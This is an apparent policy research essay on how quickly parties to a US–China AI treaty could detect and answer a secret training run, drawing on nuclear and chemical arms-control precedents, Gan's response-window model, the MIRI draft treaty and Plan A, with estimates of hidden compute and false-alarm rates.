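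Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. A 100-day training run that began on the day of the break-in would have had 12 days left by then.

The comparison is loose, because OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past agent runs and did not answer to treaty inspectors. But it reported itself, which a government breaking an agreement would not do.

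### What a late response can still undo

Some of the slow remedies in the historical cases still had value, because outsiders could see that the Krasnoyarsk radar was gone and count the chemicals removed from Syria.

A model's weights are a file, so after the run ends the violator can copy them to other computers, and no inspector could be sure of having found every copy. Even if the violator demolished the data centre in front of witnesses, it could still keep the model.

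A response that arrives just before the end of a training run may not achieve much more than one that arrives after it. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training, so a government forced to shut down a site on day 95 could move the latest copy elsewhere and finish the run there. To deny the violator most of the benefit, a shutdown would therefore have to come somewhat before the end of the run.

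In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. He argues that if monitors detect a prohibited run only after the violator has trained and copied the model, they provide "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during the run and consequences that the parties have agreed beforehand.

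Such information would still be useful, because the rival would know that the agreement had failed and could resume its own work or prepare defences against the new model. But its position would be closer to that of the United States after Russia deployed the 9M729 missile than to that of Israel when it found an unfinished reactor.

Daley also explains why governments might take a long time to agree on what they have found. To show what a data centre is doing, its operators may have to hand over records that also reveal how a company trains its models, or how much computing power a state could mobilise in a crisis. A state that fears spying will restrict those records. Critics of the agreement can then cite the remaining doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying.

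His historical example is the test ban negotiations of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. If two governments argued for a month over access to a data centre's records, they would use up almost half of the 70 days.

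Researchers have paid less attention to what should happen after detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), a survey, compares the verification measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Its analysis ends at detection, and it acknowledges that the response that follows "is not specified".

### Reasons the window may be longer than the run

A violator that needs a new data centre has to buy chips, find electricity and put up a building before it can train anything. Epoch AI already uses satellite and permit data to track the construction of large data centres. Outsiders can also estimate the size of completed data centres. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Publications* page in November 2026 estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

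If construction takes a year and a rival notices the site after a month, the time left to respond would grow from 70 days to more than 14 months, enough for five of the eleven historical responses instead of one. Another six months of warning would not be enough for a sixth, because the next fastest response took two years.

However, a new data centre is much weaker evidence of a violation than a prohibited run is, because most data centres are legal. Iran's unfinished plant at Natanz was also still legal in 2002.

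The violator may also need to do more than finish one training run. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research and development computing at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the other work has to be done before the final run. Afterward, the violator may still need to train the model further, test it and put it to use. If the advantage came six months after the run ended, five of the eleven responses would again have come in time. But a model that could write software for cyberattacks or speed up AI research might be useful almost immediately.

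Finally, the rival could resume its own training. It would not need allies, a Security Council vote or access to the violator's territory. If it had kept its researchers and chips busy with permitted work, it might be able to restart quickly. Iklé thought such restorative measures were a weak deterrent, but in this case resuming training might be enough to deny the violator a lead. The rival could still be slow to act, as the United States was in the 9M729 dispute.

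### Reasons it may be shorter

A violator may be able to divert a data centre that already serves customers, in which case there would be no construction to observe. Daley points out that the same cluster of chips may run permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The data centre may look much the same from outside whichever of these it is running.

A state might also have a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. But they cannot rule out sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 such chips if a state works hard to conceal them. They estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough attempt to trace their owners.

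A rough calculation shows what the largest of those hidden sites could do. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. In 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, 100,000 chips would perform

100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

This is about as much compute as it took to train Grok 3. A site with 10,000 chips could use more compute than it took to train GPT-4. Both models are well behind the frontier of late 2026, partly because the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. A hidden site of this size would therefore be a bigger problem for an agreement with a low limit than for one that restricts only the largest runs.

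Violators could also make a run harder to recognise by dividing it among several companies or countries. Monitors would then have to add up the parts before they knew that a violation had occurred. Daley notes that developers can sometimes get new capabilities from an existing model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions. Monitors who looked only for training runs would miss this.

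More chips can shorten the run. If doubling the computing power cut a 90-day run to 45 days, a rival that noticed on day 30 would have only 15 days left to respond. AI systems that help with research could shorten that time further by finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation.

### How the window shrinks during a pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how much time a country has to answer a secret advance. In his main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their models but continue safety research. The follower then secretly resumes its work. The leader restarts while still ahead only if

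min(D + ℓ, P) < T.

D is the time until the leader detects the advance, and ℓ is the time it then needs to restart. P is the time left in the agreed pause, after which the leader would restart anyway. T, the catch-up time, is how long the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. When most of the pause is still ahead, the condition becomes D + ℓ < T, which is Nitze's test with the catch-up time as the response window.

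The catch-up time is longer than the follower's six-month lag. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and there is less left to learn as it gets closer. In a simplified version, its own research moves at a constant speed a, and learning closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G when the leader stops, then

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a).

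In the full version, the follower's own research accelerates. Gan sets the inputs so that the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause.

The catch-up time then falls even if both countries comply and the gap between their models stays the same, because both keep adding computing power during the pause. The later the follower breaks the agreement, the faster it can catch up. In the table below, the first two columns are from Gan. The others show how many of the eleven historical responses would fit in the time left if detection takes one month.

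| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Left after one month (months) | Responses that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.00 | 5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 7.61 | 5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 6.10 | 4 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 4.74 | 3 |

A detection deadline that is adequate at the start of a pause can therefore be too long later on. Gan gives the example of a 24-month pause in which the follower starts cheating at month 12. Inspectors who detected the cheating ten months later would meet a one-year deadline, which is adequate at the start of the pause. But the follower would have caught up after 8.61 months of cheating, about six weeks before the inspectors detected it.

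Gan also works out when both countries would choose to comply. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month, the chance of catching a violation within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). As the window shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In the main example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the window falls below 6.89 months.

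That date comes earlier if the leader responds slowly. If the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, the agreement holds until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9. If it needs more than about five months, the agreement does not hold even on the first day. In the historical disputes, the median time from a formal finding to a costly measure was 14 months.

The monitoring in this example deters cheating even though cheating would probably succeed. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters the follower has only a 32 percent chance of catching it in time. In Gan's units, successful cheating is worth 3.2, compliance 2.5 and an open race 1.0. The expected value of cheating is therefore 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Reducing the chance of successful cheating to 10 percent would take about six times as much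 monitoring, more than either country in the example would pay for.

### What Gan's numbers rest on

Gan did not measure most of these inputs. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the cost of monitoring and the values each country places on survival and control, and writes that no evidence guides those values. Gan also assumes that findings are always true and public, whereas real governments would argue about them. Gan warns that the resulting dates are "not an estimated treaty lifetime".

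The result depends heavily on how fast computing power is assumed to grow. Gan assumes that the installed total doubles every six months. When Gan assumes three months instead, the agreement holds only until month 10.9. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months. That figure measures new sales rather than the installed total, but if the total also grew more slowly than Gan assumes, the window would shrink more slowly.

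Closer rivals would have less time to respond to a violation. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. If the two countries had equally capable models, any secret advance would put the violator ahead at once, so an agreement could work only if a small lead did little harm.

The leader also has to be willing to restart. In the main example it is, because it would lose more by waiting than by racing. But when Gan uses the scenario's own estimate of an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather keep waiting if the follower cheated during the first six months. A country that considered a race that dangerous might detect a violation promptly and still not resume work.

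The model also measures when the follower passes the leader's frozen level, which may not be when it gains a lasting advantage. In one case, the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader, which waits out the full 36-month pause. The leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower slows down once it is ahead because it can no longer learn from the leader, and its own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace. Gan's response window therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it before either side reached that milestone.

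## Ways to shorten the response, and what each costs

In many of the historical disputes, governments waited until they had found a violation before deciding what evidence was enough, who could inspect and what the penalty would be. Negotiators can settle much of this in advance. Nuclear and chemical agreements provide several examples, and two detailed proposals for AI borrow from them or involve the same choices.

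Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. The other proposal, Plan A, is a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together. The AI Futures Project describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

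### Detection goals

The IAEA bases its detection goals on how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form would take 7 to 10 days. Spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors therefore aim to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of material within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

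Inspectors aim to detect a violation within one month, but a state might need only 7 to 10 days to make the metal parts, so it could finish them before that deadline. More frequent checks would close this gap but cost more and disrupt the plants.

An AI agreement could base its goals on the number of chips in one place. The table uses the same H100 speed and efficiency as the earlier estimate for hidden sites.

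| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 1,700 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 28 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2 years 9 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 100 days |

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and, outside monitored facilities, clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s would need five years to exceed the training limit, so inspectors wouldn't need to check it often. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would exceed the limit in three days, and no inspectorate could promise to find it that fast.

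Breaking the limit would not by itself give the violator much, because developers had trained more capable models with more computation before the draft appeared. The model in the right-hand column, roughly the size of Grok 3, is closer to a useful one. Negotiators would have to agree on which model gives a violator an advantage, and they have much less evidence on that than the IAEA has on bomb-making.

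Both proposals expect some chips to stay hidden. A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects monitors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips and calculates that a state using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A smaller advantage could come much sooner.

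### A safety margin

In July 2015 Iran agreed to a nuclear deal with the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The American negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and its stock of low-enriched uranium by about 98 percent in return for sanctions relief.

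The margin lasted only while Iran kept to the limits. The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019. In early 2023, a senior Pentagon official estimated the breakout time at about 12 days.

An AI agreement could leave much more time to respond to a violation by destroying chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people would lose the use of existing AI, and because they think monitoring can make up for the shorter breakout time if the chips are kept. They also mention less drastic ways to gain time, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

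Better training methods would shrink any margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a hidden site that needed 12 months to train a dangerous model today would need four months if it started a year from now, and about six weeks if it started in two years. Gan's response window shrinks too, because computing power keeps growing during a pause.

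The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, a step its designers call "normally a bad idea". Limiting chips would not be enough, because much of this research needs few chips. MIRI cites early evidence that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Plan A also tries to slow the discovery of better methods.

### Deadlines for access

The Iran deal also set a deadline for inspections of suspect sites. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access within 14 days of a request, the deal's eight-member commission had seven days to decide, by at least five votes, what Iran had to do. Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could supply the five votes, so Russia, China and Iran together could not block a decision.

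Critics said 24 days was long enough to clean up a small site. American officials replied that uranium traces are very hard to remove completely. That reply would be weaker for AI, because an operator can delete a data centre's logs and move the model in much less time.

A deadline also needs a penalty for missing it. Separate safeguards rules let inspectors ask for access to a site in Iran with 24 hours' notice. When they asked to visit two sites in January 2020, Iran refused. The inspectors reached the first site in late August, after the IAEA Board had passed a resolution.

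If inspectors still had no access under the 2015 deal, other governments could use its dispute procedure, which took up to 35 days, and then its 30-day process for restoring sanctions. If each step used all its time, sanctions would return 89 days after the first request for access. On that timetable, if a rival noticed a 100-day training run on day 30, sanctions would come on day 119, almost three weeks after the run had finished.

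The Chemical Weapons Convention allows faster inspections. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The inspected member gets at least 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival and, once they arrive, has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. That member can cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

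No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one uses up political capital and risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states do not use challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

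The MIRI draft sets shorter deadlines. A state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the chemical convention allows. It must open a suspect site within 24 hours of the order for a challenge inspection, and officials may watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. But the order needs the consent of both the United States and China, the two initial members of the draft's Executive Council, so either of the two countries most able to train a prohibited model could block an inspection of its own site. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

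### How snapback works

The 2015 deal's snapback clause reversed the Security Council's usual voting rule for sanctions. The Council lifted its earlier sanctions in Resolution 2231, but they would return unless it voted to keep them lifted:

1. A party to the deal notifies the Council that another party is seriously failing to keep its commitments. This starts a 30-day clock.
2. If no Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
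3. The resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.
4. If it does not pass within the 30 days, the old sanctions return.

A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution, while one that wanted to protect Iran had nothing to veto.

The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020. Most Council members rejected the attempt because the United States had left the deal two years earlier, and the sanctions did not return in practice. Negotiators should therefore specify who may invoke such a clause and whether a party that has left the agreement keeps that right.

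### The test in 2025

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, restored inspectors' access and accounted for its highly enriched uranium.

On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained. On 26 September Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same count. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September. Under the usual procedure, Russia and China could have vetoed their return.

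Russia, China and Iran said the three European governments had no right to use the clause. They argued that the Europeans had skipped parts of the dispute procedure and broken the deal themselves, partly by keeping sanctions past October 2023, when they had promised to lift them. Iran also said its own breaches were a lawful response to the American withdrawal. The Europeans replied that they had begun the dispute procedure in January 2020 and spent years trying to settle the matter.

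The clause worked as designed, but the sanctions returned more than six years after Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019. The clause's own process took one month of that time. The Europeans started it only when their power to do so was about to expire on 18 October 2025. An automatic penalty can remove the delay caused by choosing a measure and winning a vote, but a government can still wait if it has to start the process.

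The restored UN measures include an arms embargo, asset freezes, and bans on enrichment and on work on nuclear-capable missiles. The EU and Britain quickly restored their own sanctions. Russia and China refused to recognise the UN measures, and China was then buying most of Iran's oil exports. The economic effect of snapback is hard to separate from the effects of later attacks on Iran and the American blockade.

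The sanctions have not achieved their nuclear aims, since Iran still keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites. The threat of snapback may have encouraged Iran to agree to the Cairo inspection arrangement in early September, but carrying out the threat helped end the arrangement.

### Who decides under the AI proposals

The MIRI draft uses different rules for different decisions. A technical body runs the monitoring, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

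| Decision | Whose agreement is needed | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Let a declared run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations begin | American and Chinese inspectors | The run does not begin |
| Pause a declared run | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes it | The run continues |
| Hold a challenge inspection | The United States and China | No inspection |
| Find a violation and impose a penalty | The United States and China | No finding |
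| Take "protective action" | One state | The council reviews it afterwards |

The top row resembles snapback, because disagreement leads to more restraint. The next three resemble the Security Council's veto.

Under the draft, a government that discovers a run above the limit must report it, halt it and wait for the technical body's approval before resuming. If someone else finds a suspect run and the government denies that it exists, the run does not automatically have to stop while inspectors check the facts. A site with 100,000 chips could complete 17 times the permitted computation during the five days allowed for an answer.

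The draft sets graduated penalties. The council can order extra monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action. Protective action can include cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes.

Plan A begins with a pause on all new training runs, according to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. This makes suspect runs easier to judge, because monitors only have to establish whether a data centre is training any new model. Training later resumes in data centres that both countries can audit. Each side can then see the other's research, and if one objects to something, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". The two sides could argue for a long time while the disputed work continues.

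The scenario's strongest penalty, "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", depends on where the data centres are. China builds its new ones in Canada, and the United States builds its new ones in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each country destroys its own chips because it expects its rival to seize them. This could be quick, but it is meant for the end of the whole agreement, and neither country would want to use it over one missed declaration.

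Daley suggests milder consequences for AI violations, such as extra inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a standing power to stop training, a global "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to computing power.

### How many innocent runs would stop

Stopping a run at the first alarm saves time, but most alarms may be false. Suppose that developers declare 1,000 training runs a year and two of them secretly break the rules. Monitoring flags 90 percent of the violations and, by mistake, 1 percent of the innocent runs. In an average year it flags

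0.90 × 2 = 1.8 violations and 0.01 × 998 ≈ 10 innocent runs.

Although the monitoring is fairly accurate, only about 15 percent of the alarms are real because innocent runs far outnumber violations.

A second, independent check would help. If it also detects 90 percent of violations but wrongly confirms 10 percent of the false alarms, the results change as follows:

| Rule | Innocent runs stopped each year | Violations caught (of 2) | Share of stops that are correct |
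|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first alarm | 10 | 1.8 | 15% |
| Stop only after a second check | 1 | 1.6 | 62% |

Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If monitoring has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one during a 100-day run is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. An automatic stop would then interrupt about 95 compliant runs a year instead of 10.

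All these rates are invented for illustration, and the real ones may be much better or worse. MIRI calls research on checking how chips are used "nascent".

An alarm that is only 15 percent likely to be real can still justify a stop if missing a violation would do more than about 5.5 times as much harm as interrupting an innocent run. A short pause does fairly little harm, because developers can resume from their latest saved copy. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 idle costs $4.8 million a day, so a five-day check would cost the developer $24 million and a 24-day check about $115 million.

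The least disruptive sensible rule is probably to pause a run at the first alarm, complete the second check within days, and let the run resume if that check finds no violation. Sanctions should wait for the second check because they are harder to undo than a pause. Even after both checks, 38 percent of the accused would be innocent in this example, which is far too many for an automatic military response.

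### Objections and replies

A powerful state may refuse any agreement that removes its veto. Scher and colleagues accept vetoes for the United States and China because an agreement would fail without both countries. Iran was in a much weaker position when it accepted snapback. But an American or Chinese government might accept a rule that pauses its own training run on the same evidence that would pause its rival's. A compromise is to let officials act at once but require political approval afterwards. Under the MIRI draft, urgent changes to the training limits take effect immediately but lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.

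Inspections may also help a rival to spy. The MIRI draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility and allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites. Yet it also requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Daley, by contrast, wants monitoring to reveal whether a state has complied and as little else as possible, with records that let the state check what the monitors collected. He concedes that some leakage is unavoidable.

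Pausing work at a known site could shorten the response. Monitors can confirm that chips have no power without learning how a company trains its models, so a state could prove that a run had stopped before it agreed to a fuller inspection. This would not help with a site that nobody had found.

A government might also raise false alarms to slow a rival. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If each one stopped work at the same data centre for five days, the developer would lose 100 days, as long as a whole training run. The chemical convention discourages abuse by allowing the Executive Council to make the accuser pay for a frivolous inspection. An AI agreement could add compensation for the lost computing time, or limit how often one site can be stopped without new evidence. Automatic triggers would reduce the need for accusations, but only if both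 governments trusted the instruments. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A still requires the parties to trust the monitoring hardware, the rules of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes.

Fast responses could also turn a mistake into a war. *AI 2040 Is It Actually a Deal* contrasts nuclear deterrence, where radar stations can detect a missile launch, with AI, where the signs of a violation may be so unclear that experts disagree about whether it has happened. Under the MIRI draft, states should try sanctions and other measures before force, except in emergencies. A state that uses force should explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and other members should not retaliate. A country whose data centre had just been bombed over disputed evidence might well retaliate anyway.
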